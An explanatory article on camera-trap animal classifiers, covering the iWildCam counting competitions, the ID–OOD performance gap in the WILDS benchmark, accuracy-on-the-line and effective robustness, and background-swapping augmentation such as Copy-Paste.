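In 2021 the organizers asked entrants to count the individuals of each species in each sequence, because ecologists need counts as well as species to estimate population size. Adding up the animals in every frame counts the same animal several times, while using a single frame misses animals that have left or not yet arrived. The images came from a cleaned version of the 2020 collection. Between 3 and 30 people counted the animals in each test sequence, but entrants received no counts for the training images.

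The metric was the root-mean-squared error of the counts for each species, averaged over all species. If $c_{s}$ is the true count of a species in sequence $s$, $p_{s}$ the predicted count and $N$ the number of sequences, the error for that species is

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{s}(p_{s}-c_{s})^2}{N}}$$

Most species are absent from most sequences, so a program that always predicts zero has a small error, 0.0394 on the full test set. Naming the wrong species adds more error than predicting zero. If a program labels five baboons as five monkeys of another species, its counts are off by five for both species, whereas a prediction of zero is off by five for baboons only.

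This penalty made species recognition matter a great deal, as the organizers' trials show. They estimated the number of animals from the frame with the most high-confidence MegaDetector boxes, then combined this count with two sets of species labels. With labels from their 2020 baseline, the error was 0.0589, worse than always answering zero. With the 2020 winner's labels, it fell to 0.0372. Only the labels differed, so this comparison shows the winning classifier's value more clearly than its leaderboard rank does. The error was lower still, at 0.0359, when they assumed one animal for each species the winner's classifier had named, so counting boxes did not help here.

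The 2021 winners were from the Federal University of Amazonas in Brazil. *Counting Animals in Camera-Traps Image Sequences without Count Labels* (Cunha, Colonna and dos Santos, 2026) describes their method. They kept the organizers' counting rule and built a better classifier, training one EfficientNet-B2 on whole images and another on crops. They combined the two models with Megvii's weights and averaged the predictions over the non-empty images of each sequence. The system assigned every animal in a sequence to one species.

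For the rare species, they used Balanced Group Softmax. They sorted the classes into four groups by number of training images: fewer than 10, 10 to 99, 100 to 999, and 1,000 or more. Within a group, the classifier compares each species only with others of similar frequency and with a catch-all class for everything else, so a species with eight images is not compared directly with one that has eight thousand.

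Cunha and colleagues measured the effect of three later choices. Adding mirrored copies reduced the error from 0.0315 to 0.0306. Averaging the predictions over a sequence, instead of letting its images vote, reduced it to 0.0295. An average takes account of how confident each prediction is, so one clear view can outweigh two blurred ones. Counting boxes with a confidence above 0.8 instead of 0.9 reduced the error to 0.0293. They also tried to count by tracking individual animals from frame to frame, which they considered more natural, but ran out of time to explore it.

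The organizers limited the 2022 competition to counting because they had found it difficult to interpret the results of two hard tasks at once. Two methods that correct MegaDetector's boxes before counting them came first and third. The competition does not appear to have run since, so 2020 would be the last edition devoted to identifying species at unseen cameras.

### How much a winning score can show

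The published results cover only unseen cameras, so they can't be used to measure how much accuracy drops from training cameras to new ones. Schneider's 93.4% might be one point below what his networks would have scored at their training cameras, or five. A method can also rank higher by improving recognition at all cameras, as cropping did in the Southwest study, without reducing that drop.

A win also doesn't show which part of an entry was responsible. Schneider's entry differed from the baseline in network design, number of networks, image size, pretraining and the alterations made during training. Cunha and colleagues varied only choices made after training the classifiers, so the contributions of the crops and of Balanced Group Softmax to their score are unknown.

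Final scores may also overstate how well the entries would work at new sites. During a contest, Kaggle shows entrants their scores on one part of the test set, then bases the final ranking on the rest. In 2018 it used a random half for the final ranking. If the split ignored which camera took each picture, both halves came from the same unseen cameras, and entrants could have used their interim scores to choose settings that happened to suit those cameras. A team in the field gets no such feedback from a new site until someone labels pictures there.

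Small differences can also decide the top places. The first two entries of 2021 had errors of 0.02933 and 0.02938, a difference of 0.2%. The winners would have come second if they had kept their original box threshold of 0.9, so the order could easily have been reversed on another set of cameras.

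## How large is the drop in the WILDS version of iWildCam?

iWildCam2020-WILDS, the benchmark that grew out of the 2020 competition, has test images from both seen and unseen cameras, so researchers can measure the gap directly, which the competition results did not allow. Koh and colleagues trained a standard classifier on it and measured a macro F1 of 47.0 at seen cameras and 31.0 at unseen ones, a gap of 16 points. The same classifier's accuracy fell by only 4 points, from 75.7% to 71.6%. To judge how large the drop really is, one has to know what is in the test sets and how much the scores depend on the particular cameras in them.

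### Five sets of images

Koh and colleagues built the WILDS version from the 2020 competition's training data. They did not use the competition's test set because the organizers planned to reuse it in a later contest. They also applied the corrections made for the 2021 competition, which removed an "unknown" class and some pictures taken indoors or with people in the background. This left 203,029 images from 323 cameras in several countries. One of the 182 classes is "empty", which covers about a third of the images. The next most common are ocellated turkey (8%), great curassow (6%) and impala (4%). The cameras supplied between 1 and 8,494 images each, with a median of 194.

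WILDS first drew cameras at random for the two OOD sets. It then split the remaining cameras' images by date, so the ID sets come from different days than the training images. A camera with too few dates to appear in the training set and both ID sets went entirely into training.

| Set | Cameras | Images | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 243 | 129,809 | Fitting the model |
| ID validation | Same as training | 7,314 | Checking the model at seen cameras during development |
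| ID test | Same as training | 8,154 | Final score at seen cameras |
| OOD validation | 32 others | 14,961 | Choosing settings and when to stop training |
| OOD test | 48 others | 42,791 | Final score at unseen cameras |

Like the competition organizers, Koh and colleagues removed test images of any class absent from the training set. The gap therefore excludes failures on new species, which lowered some of the scores in the Alberta study.

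Unlike the competition, the benchmark uses macro F1 instead of accuracy as its main metric and scores each image separately, even if it belongs to a burst. Its baseline classifier also does not use MegaDetector, the animal detector that the leading competition entries relied on. Koh and colleagues left it out because its training images are not public, which makes controlled experiments difficult, and because boxes around animals cost more to produce than species labels. The leaderboard accepts results that use a detector but marks them as such. The 16-point gap was therefore measured on a classifier that takes one whole image at a time.

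### Sixteen points or four?

The baseline is a ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned it with standard training for 12 passes over the data, on images resized to 448 by 448 pixels. They trained it three times with different random seeds and averaged the scores.

| Metric | ID validation | OOD validation | Gap | ID test | OOD test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
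| Macro F1 | 48.8 | 37.4 | 11.4 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Accuracy (%) | 82.5 | 62.7 | 19.8 | 75.7 | 71.6 | 4.1 |

Macro F1 falls much more than accuracy on the test sets, but on the validation sets accuracy falls more, by 20 points compared with 11 for macro F1. The validation scores therefore do not support concluding from the test scores that the classifier still handles common animals well at new cameras and fails mainly on rare ones.

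A more likely explanation is that the share of empty images varies from camera to camera, and accuracy depends heavily on that share. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of empty images everywhere, but its accuracy on animals falls from 65% at seen cameras to 50% at unseen ones. If 35% of the images from seen cameras are empty, its overall accuracy there is 73.8%. If half of the images from unseen cameras are empty, its overall accuracy there is 70.0%, a drop of about 4 points. If only a fifth are empty, its overall accuracy is 58.0%, a drop of about 16 points, even though it is just as accurate on animals as before.

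These numbers are invented, but Koh and colleagues attribute part of the difference between their OOD sets to the same cause, a smaller share of empty images from the cameras in the validation set. So the 4-point drop in accuracy is a poor guide to how well the classifier identifies animals at a new site.

Macro F1 is less sensitive to this, because "empty" is only one class among many. It depends instead on which rare species each set contains. The two metrics can rank methods differently. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) tested a training method called Fish on an earlier version of the dataset, with 186 classes. Fish gained about one point of accuracy over standard training but lost about one point of macro F1, which suggests that it did better on common species and worse on rare ones.

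### Are the test cameras simply harder?

A model might score lower at the test cameras because their pictures are harder to classify, for example because the animals are farther away. Some of the drop would then remain even if the model had trained on images from those cameras. Koh and colleagues describe an experiment that would settle this. It would compare the usual model with one whose training data include other images from the test cameras, using the same test images for both.

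They did this for another dataset in the collection, in which the task is to find tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. Moving one of that hospital's ten slides into the training set raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the low accuracy was not mainly due to the slides being harder to classify. They did not run the experiment on camera traps. They reasoned that the training and test cameras should be about equally hard because hundreds of cameras had been randomly assigned to the sets. They therefore expected a proper comparison to still show a gap, but they noted how much the cameras vary and recommended measuring the gap.

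The two OOD sets in WILDS are random draws from the same pool of cameras, yet the baseline's macro F1 is 6.4 points higher on the validation set than on the test set. Some of that gap is expected, because the model's settings were chosen to suit the validation set. But accuracy is 8.9 points lower on the validation set, which tuning cannot explain. Even at seen cameras, accuracy is 82.5% on one set of days and 75.7% on another.

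A test set of 48 cameras is small when some cameras take thousands of pictures and others only a handful. If the camera with 8,494 images were in the OOD test set, it would supply a fifth of the images. The published standard deviation of the OOD macro F1, 1.3 points, reflects only the variation between three random seeds. All three runs used the same test cameras, so it does not include the variation from which cameras were chosen, which appears to be larger.

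Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) came closest to the missing experiment in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. They added 819,120 images from 3,215 more cameras in the same collection. They intended the new images to serve as unlabelled data, but the labels existed, so they could also train a model on all the images with labels.

| Standard training on | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 | Gap |
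|---|---|---|---|
| The original 243 cameras | 46.7 | 30.6 | 16.1 |
| The same, with randomly altered training images | 47.0 | 32.2 | 14.8 |
| The original cameras plus 3,215 others, all labelled | 54.6 | 44.0 | 10.6 |

The first row closely reproduces the original result. In the last row, a model that had never seen the test cameras gained about 12 points on their images, so those images are not impossibly hard. The ID score also rose by nearly 8 points, so the gap narrowed by only about 4. The larger training set had about 14 times as many cameras and 7 times as many images, and probably many more pictures of rare species, so the gain may not come from the variety of backgrounds. The remaining gap could be a real effect of new cameras or a harder test set, and only training on the test cameras could separate the two.

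### Wrong labels and rare species

Some of the labels are wrong, mostly because some ecologists label whole bursts at once. Koh and colleagues point out that these errors limit how well any model can score, but are equally present in the ID and OOD sets. If the errors lower both scores by the same proportion, they make the gap look slightly smaller than it is. They could also widen the gap if, for example, people regularly labelled one camera's empty frames as a particular animal. A model could learn to do the same at that camera, which would raise its score only on the ID test.

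Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, excluded possibly mislabelled frames when they scored their models. They kept a frame only if its label was "empty" or if MegaDetector had found an animal in it with at least 95% confidence. This removes many mislabelled frames, but probably also some correctly labelled ones in which the animal is small or half hidden, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of other studies.

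Rare species are a bigger source of uncertainty. Many classes have ten or fewer images in the test set. Miller and colleagues estimated a margin of error for each class by treating its F1 like a proportion. For a class with $n_i$ test images, they took the standard 95% interval for a success rate when half of $n_i$ trials succeed, and called half its width $\delta_i$. With ten images, $\delta_i$ is about 0.31, so a measured F1 of 0.50 could stand for anything from 0.19 to 0.81. Averaging over $C$ classes reduces the uncertainty, and the margin for macro F1 is

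$$\pm\frac{\bar{\delta}}{\sqrt{C}}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average of the classes' margins. For 100 classes with an average margin of 0.3, this comes to 3 points either way. Miller and colleagues call the method somewhat pessimistic for individual classes. On the other hand, it treats images as independent, which pictures from the same burst are not. They rejected the usual alternative, recomputing the score on random resamples of the test set, because some resamples would contain no images of the rarest species and bias the result.

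A margin of this size leaves little doubt that the 16-point gap is real, but makes it hard to tell which of two models is better when their scores differ by a point or two, as they often do in comparisons of training methods.

### Choosing a model without seeing the test cameras

Anyone training a classifier for new sites must decide, without labels from those sites, when to stop training and which version to keep. WILDS provides the 32 OOD validation cameras for this purpose. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) reran the baseline with the official code to see how well this works.

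The official code checks the model once per pass through the training data, or about every 8,100 steps. Irie and colleagues checked it every 1,000 steps and kept the best version. The best OOD validation accuracy rose from 64.7% to 66.6%, and the best macro F1 from 36.2 to 38.3. Part of this gain may be due to chance, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, even if none of the models is better.

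Irie and colleagues also found that the best version depends on the metric. The version with the highest validation accuracy reached 66.6% but had a macro F1 of 36.6. The version with the highest macro F1, 38.3, had an accuracy of 64.1%. Two groups could therefore report different results for the same training run if one selects by accuracy and the other by macro F1. Irie and colleagues ask researchers to state which metric they used.

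The version that had been 2.5 points ahead on validation scored 68.6% at the test cameras, and the other scored 69.0%. The original baseline had a lower validation accuracy than either (62.7%) but a higher test accuracy (71.6%). Accuracy varies by two or three points from seed to seed, so the reversal may be chance, but the validation score was little help in choosing between these models.

This is not surprising, since the validation cameras differ from the test cameras as much as the training cameras do. Each camera also records few species. Irie and colleagues found between 1 and 24 of the 182 classes at each camera in the dataset, and fewer than 5 at half of the cameras. A score from 32 such cameras therefore mostly measures how well a model recognizes the animals that happen to live there.

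Unseen cameras may still be slightly better than seen ones for choosing a model's settings. When Koh and colleagues chose the baseline's settings on the ID validation set instead of the OOD one, its OOD macro F1 was 29.8 rather than 31.0, while its ID score hardly changed. That difference is about the size of the variation between seeds. A field team that holds back labelled cameras for validation faces the same difficulty, usually with fewer cameras than WILDS has.

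### Better at seen cameras, better at unseen ones

Large differences between models carry over to new cameras, although validation scores are weak guides to small differences. Miller and colleagues trained ten network designs on iWildCam2020-WILDS with a range of training settings, some from scratch and some starting from ImageNet pretraining. When they plotted each model's OOD macro F1 against its ID macro F1, the points fell roughly along straight lines, so models that did better at seen cameras generally did better at unseen ones.

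The lines are straight only after a change of scale. A score cannot go above 1, so a straight line on ordinary axes must eventually stop fitting. Miller and colleagues used the probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, which is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0 and 1. A score of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.31 becomes about −0.50 and 0.16 becomes about −1.

Pretrained models and models trained from scratch follow separate lines on iWildCam. The fit is fairly tight for the 66 pretrained models, with an R² of 0.881, so the ID score accounts for 88% of the variation in the (transformed) OOD score. For the 63 models trained from scratch, R² is only 0.536. Both fits are looser than those on most of the other datasets in the study. R² was 0.984 on a satellite-image dataset from the same benchmark and above 0.99 on several tests with small photographs of everyday objects.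 Removing the doubtful frames raised R² on iWildCam by only one or two hundredths, so label noise of that kind is not the main reason for the scatter.

The high R² also reflects the wide range of models, some of which were very poor. A line can fit well across such a range and still fail to rank two good models with similar ID scores. The high R² therefore doesn't conflict with the findings of Irie and colleagues, who compared versions of one model that were only a few points apart.

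Miller and colleagues give a simplified mathematical setting in which such a line must appear. Two classes form clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. At the new site, the distance between the class centres shrinks or grows by a factor $\alpha$, the spread of each cloud changes by a factor $\gamma$, and the centres also shift in some random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

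$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy})$$

and the approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows. The random shift hardly matters, because in a space with many dimensions it is nearly at right angles to whatever the classifier relies on. All classifiers then lose by the same rule. A classifier whose pretraining data contained information about the shift is an exception and can lie above the line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may help on iWildCam in this way, since it shows objects from more viewpoints than a few hundred fixed cameras do. The setting has two classes and measures accuracy, so it can only suggest why 182 classes and macro F1 behave similarly.

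### An earlier split hid the relation

The first version of iWildCam2020-WILDS divided images from the seen cameras at random, which let near-copies of training images into the ID test set. The current version, 2.0, divides them by date. Miller and colleagues repeated their experiment on the old version and found a much weaker relation between ID and OOD scores. The pretrained models had similarly high ID scores but widely different OOD scores.

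Memorization of the near-copies would explain this. The runs on the old version also used smaller images, slightly different settings and no filter for doubtful labels, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the split is the main cause. They note that some near-duplicates remain in version 2.0, especially empty frames taken by one camera at similar times of day. The current ID score may therefore still be somewhat too high.

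Results from the first version of the iWildCam dataset should not be mixed with results from later versions. The version numbers are easy to confuse, because the extension by Sagawa and colleagues is also called version 2.0, though that number refers to the whole WILDS collection. The extension did not change the labelled images or the metrics, and the WILDS website describes results from before it as directly comparable with later ones.

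### Effective robustness

The line also gives a fairer way to compare models than the gap does. Very poor models have small gaps, because they have little to lose. Effective robustness is a model's OOD score minus the OOD score that the line predicts from its ID score. If the line has slope $a$ and intercept $b$ on the probit scale, then

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{OOD} - \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID}) + b\big)$$

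with both scores written as fractions. Suppose the line passes through the baseline's scores and has a slope of 1, which gives an intercept of −0.42. Two invented models can then be compared with the baseline:

| Model | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 | Gap | Predicted OOD | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 31.0 | 0 |
| Stronger network | 55.0 | 38.4 | 16.6 | 38.4 | 0 |
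| Weaker network with a special training method | 40.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 |

The stronger network has the largest gap and no effective robustness, but it is still the best choice for a biologist at a new site because it gives fewer wrong labels than the weaker one. The weaker network loses less than its in-distribution score predicts, which makes it interesting to researchers looking for methods that deal specifically with new cameras.

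Miller and colleagues found something similar with weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Pretrained models trained with the penalty tended to lie above the line for those trained without it, but the models that scored best at both seen and unseen cameras did not use it. Effective robustness also depends on the line it is measured from. Pretrained models have positive effective robustness relative to the line for models trained from scratch, but by definition they average about zero relative to their own line.

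### Does the line always hold?

Later experiments on iWildCam support it. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found the same two lines, one for models pretrained on ImageNet and one for models trained from scratch on iWildCam. The models scattered around the line at every stage of fine-tuning, with no clear trend, although earlier work on other datasets had found that pretrained models lose effective robustness as fine-tuning goes on. Even CLIP models, which were pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, fell on the ImageNet line after fine-tuning.

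On other data, the relation between ID and OOD accuracy can weaken or reverse. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that some models gain OOD accuracy at the expense of ID accuracy on the tumour dataset from WILDS. This can happen when a shortcut, such as the background, suggests the wrong label in the new setting, because a model that relies on it more does better on the ID test and worse on the OOD test. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) found no strong relation in data where the link between source and label changes. However, it measured accuracy on the worst-scoring group and compared five runs that differed only in their random seeds, which is a narrow range for detecting a linear relation.

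Wrong labels can make such a reversal more likely. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) added label noise to handwritten digits whose colour was a shortcut to the answer. Models with better ID accuracy also had better OOD accuracy when there was a little noise, but worse OOD accuracy when there was a lot. The reversal appeared when the networks fitted the noisy labels completely and went away when training stopped earlier. Camera-trap data have wrong labels and may well have shortcuts in their backgrounds, but ID and OOD performance are still positively related among models on iWildCam.

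Shortcuts would also bias a method, described in *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), for estimating a model's accuracy on new data without labels. The method would suit a team that has just collected its first pictures from a new site. When accuracies follow a line, the rate at which two models give the same answer follows the same line, and a team can measure that rate on unlabelled images. In the paper's experiments with a shortcut in the data, however, accuracy followed a moon-shaped curve and agreement lay above it. An estimate based on agreement would then be too high, because models that share a shortcut make the same mistakes.

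## Why do backgrounds mislead the classifier, and does changing them help?

A fixed camera shows the same scene in every picture, and usually only a few species pass through it. A network can therefore lower its training loss by learning which scene goes with which species, like the model that recognized the water trough instead of the cow. Researchers have tried to break this link by changing the backgrounds of the training images. The best-known method raised macro F1 at unseen cameras from about 30 to about 36.

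Pictures from different cameras are easy to tell apart, even when they show the same species. In *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to distinguish pictures of a species at one camera from pictures of the same species at another. The networks got only 0.7% of new pictures wrong on average, across 15 randomly chosen combinations of species and camera. Since the species was the same, the networks must have used other differences between the cameras' pictures, such as scenery, light or image quality. An ordinary species classifier could use these differences too, but this test does not show that it does.

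Background details can coincide with a species by chance. Suppose five training cameras photograph zebras, and half of all cameras have a fallen log in view. The probability that all five zebra cameras show a log is 1 in 32. If there are 500 independent details, each as common as the log, about 16 will appear at all five cameras. Hardly any other camera will have all 16, so together they identify zebras in the training data almost perfectly. Ten thousand more pictures from the same five cameras would not remove the coincidence, but using ten zebra cameras instead of five would reduce the expected number of shared details from about 16 to about 0.5. This fits the Southwest study, where using four times as many images from the same cameras raised accuracy at unseen cameras by less than three points.

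### Habitat is a real clue

Some of the background is useful for identifying animals. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, point out that some iWildCam cameras stand in dry Kenyan savanna and others in leafy Guatemalan forest, where a wild African elephant is very unlikely to appear. Many of the animals are blurred, distant, camouflaged or half hidden, and identifying their species may require information about the habitat.

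Gao and colleagues sort image features into four kinds, by whether they help predict the species across all cameras and whether they vary from camera to camera.

| | Predicts the species across all cameras | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Varies from camera to camera | Habitat, such as savanna or forest ("robust") | Details of the scene, such as two trees or three ("spurious") |
| Similar at all cameras | The animal's own appearance | Chance variation, such as which way the animal faces |

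The spurious details are unrelated to species across the whole population of cameras, and they correlate with species in the training data only because those data come from a limited number of cameras.

Augmentation means altering training images while keeping their labels, so that a network cannot rely on whatever the alteration changes. A generic augmentation, such as flipping the image, changes only chance variation. A domain-invariant augmentation randomizes everything that differs between cameras, including the habitat. Gao and colleagues propose targeted augmentation, which randomizes the details of the scene but keeps the habitat. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) starts from a similar observation that, in iWildCam, a pattern useful for prediction may not hold equally at all cameras.

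### How the number of cameras limits learning

Gao and colleagues analysed these options in a simplified setting, where a linear model predicts a number $y$ instead of a species. Each camera $d$ has a list of $p_{\text{robust}}$ habitat attributes, $\mu^{(d)}_{\text{robust}}$, and a list of $p_{\text{spu}}$ scene details, $\mu^{(d)}_{\text{spu}}$. Every entry in both lists is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. The model does not observe these values directly. It observes features of each image that scatter around the camera's values with variance $\sigma^2$. The number to predict is

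$$y = \beta_{\text{obj}}^{\top}x_{\text{obj}} + \beta_{\text{robust}}^{\top}\mu^{(d)}_{\text{robust}} + \varepsilon$$

where $x_{\text{obj}}$ describes the animal, the vectors $\beta_{\text{obj}}$ and $\beta_{\text{robust}}$ give the weight of each feature, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The scene details do not appear in the formula, so the best possible model would ignore them.

Let $D$ be the number of training cameras and $p_{\text{dom}} = p_{\text{robust}} + p_{\text{spu}}$ the total number of features that vary between cameras. The variance ratio $\gamma^2 = \tau^2/\sigma^2$ compares the differences between cameras with the differences between images from one camera. Gao and colleagues measure a model by its excess risk, which is its expected squared error at new cameras minus that of the best possible linear model. For a model trained with domain-invariant augmentation, the excess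 risk is exactly

$$K = \frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

where $\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared habitat weights. $K$ is thus the price of discarding all background information, and it stays the same however many cameras there are.

For a model trained without augmentation on fewer cameras than there are varying features ($D < p_{\text{dom}}$), the excess risk is at least

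$$K\left(1-\frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\right)$$

With targeted augmentation it is at most

$$K\left(\frac{1}{D}+\frac{2\,(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{robust}})}{D\,(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$$

where $r$ is any number between 0 and 1 that satisfies $D > 2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{robust}})/(1-r)^2$. This bound also requires $\gamma^2 > 1$.

In their simulations, Gao and colleagues set $\gamma^2$ to 10 and used 5 habitat attributes and 500 scene details, so $p_{\text{dom}}$ was 505. With these values and the 243 training cameras of iWildCam2020-WILDS, the factor for training without augmentation is 1 − 243/505, or about 0.52. The excess risk is therefore at least about half of what it would be if the model discarded all background information. For targeted augmentation, $r$ can be as high as 0.3, which makes the factor 1/243 + 118.8/(243 × 16), or about 0.035. Targeted augmentation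 is therefore guaranteed to reduce the excess risk by a large amount, from at least 0.52$K$ to at most 0.035$K$.

These dimensions are illustrative, and nobody measured them on iWildCam. If 1,000 features varied between cameras, the factor for training without augmentation would be 0.76, and if only 250 did, it would be 0.03, so the bounds' general behavior is more useful than these exact values. Without augmentation, the model has to learn 505 weights from 243 combinations of habitat and scenery, so many different sets of weights fit the training cameras equally well. Targeted augmentation removes the 500 scene details, leaving 5 weights to learn from the same 243 cameras.

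The bounds assume an unlimited number of images from each camera, so more images from the same cameras cannot solve the problem. Generic augmentation helps a model learn from few images, so under this assumption it has the same lower bound as no augmentation. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, generic augmentation made no difference with 100,000 training examples. With 5,000, it reduced the error at new domains by keeping the model from memorizing individual examples. With 5,000 examples and few domains, discarding all the domain-dependent features also beat training without augmentation.

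The analysis also assumes that training and test cameras are drawn at random from the same population, as they are in WILDS. A team that moves its cameras to another continent cannot rely on this assumption. Forests there may contain quite different species from those in the training data, so a model that still uses habitat to predict species could do worse than one that no longer does.

### Pasting animals onto other backgrounds

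For camera traps, Gao and colleagues' targeted augmentation is called Copy-Paste. It needs a mask, an outline that separates the animal from the background. The organizers of the 2021 competition had released masks for all the labelled images, made by running MegaDetector and then having a second model trace the animal inside each box. The procedure for one training image is:

1. If the image is empty, leave it as it is.
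2. Otherwise, list the empty training images that may serve as a new background. If there are none, leave the image as it is.
3. Cut out the animal with its mask.
4. Pick one of the listed backgrounds at random, paste the animal onto it, and keep the species label.

Of the training set's 129,809 images, 48,021 are empty and can serve as new backgrounds. The "All Backgrounds" version can place an animal on any of them. The "Same Y" version, named after the symbol for the label, uses only backgrounds from cameras that also recorded the animal's species. A giraffe can then appear in front of a different group of trees in the savanna but not in a rainforest.

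Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and compared Copy-Paste with several generic augmentations. RandAugment applies randomly chosen edits, such as rotation and colour changes. Cutout blanks out a square of the image. MixUp overlays two images and blends their labels, while CutMix replaces a rectangle of one image with a piece of another. LISA uses MixUp or CutMix to combine images of the same species from different cameras. They gave each method ten tuning runs and averaged the scores over five random seeds.

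| Training images | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 46.5 | 30.2 | 16.3 |
| CutMix | 45.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| MixUp | 45.5 | 28.9 | 16.6 |
| LISA | 45.4 | 29.6 | 15.8 |
| Cutout | 47.9 | 32.6 | 15.3 |
| RandAugment | 48.9 | 33.3 | 15.6 |
| Copy-Paste, any background | 47.1 | 34.7 | 12.4 |
| Copy-Paste, cameras that saw the species | 50.2 | 36.5 | 13.7 |

Copy-Paste with matched backgrounds gained 6.3 points at unseen cameras over unaltered images and 3.2 over RandAugment, the best alternative. The standard errors are between 0.2 and 0.5 points, so differences between seeds do not explain the result. *Connect Later* (Qu and Xie, 2024) repeated the comparison with 15 runs and found a similar gain, from 30.4 to 36.1. Copy-Paste also has positive effective robustness, meaning it scores above the line fitted by Miller and colleagues, whereas the useful generic augmentations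 only move a model along that line.

The comparison favours Copy-Paste in one respect, because its masks depend on MegaDetector and so provide information about where the animal is that RandAugment does not use. But the detector is needed only to prepare the training images. At a new site, the classifier still receives the whole picture.

### What the two versions of Copy-Paste show

The score fell from 36.5 to 34.7 when animals could be pasted onto any background, which suggests that keeping the habitat helps. To check this explanation, Gao and colleagues pasted animals only onto backgrounds from the same country, using approximate coordinates that were available for around half of the cameras. They treated all the cameras with unknown locations as one more country. The OOD score was 36.7, almost the same as with backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the species. They found the same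 pattern in bird-call recordings. Macro F1 at new microphones was 27.8 without augmentation, 33.7 when they pasted calls onto recordings from any region, and 37.8 when they used only recordings from the same region.

Still, 4.5 of the 6.3 points gained on iWildCam came from pasting animals onto any background, without matching the habitat. This version might have been expected to help little, because in the mathematical analysis a model that loses the habitat incurs the full penalty $K$. One possible reason it helped is that iWildCam has few images of many species, as in the small simulation, where discarding the background could help. Another is that the augmentation did not remove the habitat completely. Gao and colleagues altered each image with a probability tuned between 0.5 and 0.9, so at least a tenth of the animal images kept their real surroundings.

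The comparison also does not prove that habitat accounts for the other 1.8 points. Cameras that recorded the same species, or stand in the same country, may also be of the same make, produce similar colour tones or sit at a similar distance from the animals. A giraffe pasted into a savanna also looks more like a real photograph than one pasted into a rainforest. Separating these explanations would require pasting animals onto backgrounds from the right habitat but a different project with different equipment.

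Restricting backgrounds to cameras that saw the species also has a drawback. If only one training camera recorded a species, its animals can be pasted only onto other backgrounds from that camera, so the species stays paired with that camera's scene. Allowing any background would break this pairing. This matters for macro F1, but Gao and colleagues do not report separate scores for species seen at one camera and species seen at many.

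Matching the backgrounds also helped more at seen cameras than at unseen ones. Compared with using any background, it raised the ID score by 3.1 points and the OOD score by 1.8, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 13.7 points. Most of the original 16.3-point gap remains with matched backgrounds. Some of it may still come from backgrounds, because Copy-Paste does not fully break the pairing, and some may come from causes that pasting does not address.

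Copy-Paste helps a stronger model less. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned web images, Copy-Paste raised its OOD score from 43.5 to 45.5 and its ID score from 55.6 to 56.6. Even without Copy-Paste, CLIP scored seven points higher than the ResNet-50 did with it.

### Why some generic augmentations help and others hurt

RandAugment's gain of about three points is fairly consistent. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching*, a 2023 paper, reports an OOD score of 33.8 for RandAugment and also tests a new use for altered images. Sagawa and colleagues had earlier gained 1.6 points from random alterations. MixUp and CutMix lowered the score by one to two points. Gao and colleagues suggest that these two methods also distort the animal and the habitat. For example, overlaying a deer on a jaguar makes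 both animals harder to recognize.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of each augmentation more exactly by training networks to tell groups of altered images apart and recording how often the networks confused two groups. An error of 50% would mean that the groups had become indistinguishable.

| Alteration | Error, same species at different cameras | Error, different species at the same camera | Error, different species at different cameras |
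|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| RandAugment | 22.4% | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Copy-Paste | 25.4% | 3.1% | 6.3% |

A good augmentation for new sites should blur the differences between cameras but preserve those between species. RandAugment and Copy-Paste blur the differences between cameras about equally, but RandAugment also makes different species at the same camera much easier to confuse, with an error of 12.5% against 3.1% for Copy-Paste. That difference is fourfold, though small differences would mean little because the errors are averages over few groups.

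Qu and Xie used the same kind of measurement to explain why contrastive pretraining did little for iWildCam. In this form of pretraining, a network learns without labels to give two altered versions of an image similar internal descriptions. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained this way on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on unaltered images. Its OOD score was 31.2, hardly better than the 30.4 of their standard baseline. According to earlier theory, contrastive pretraining carries over between domains if the alterations are less likely to change both the species and the camera than to change either one alone. This condition narrowly failed on iWildCam, where the measured value was 0.076 for changing both and 0.071 for changing only the species.

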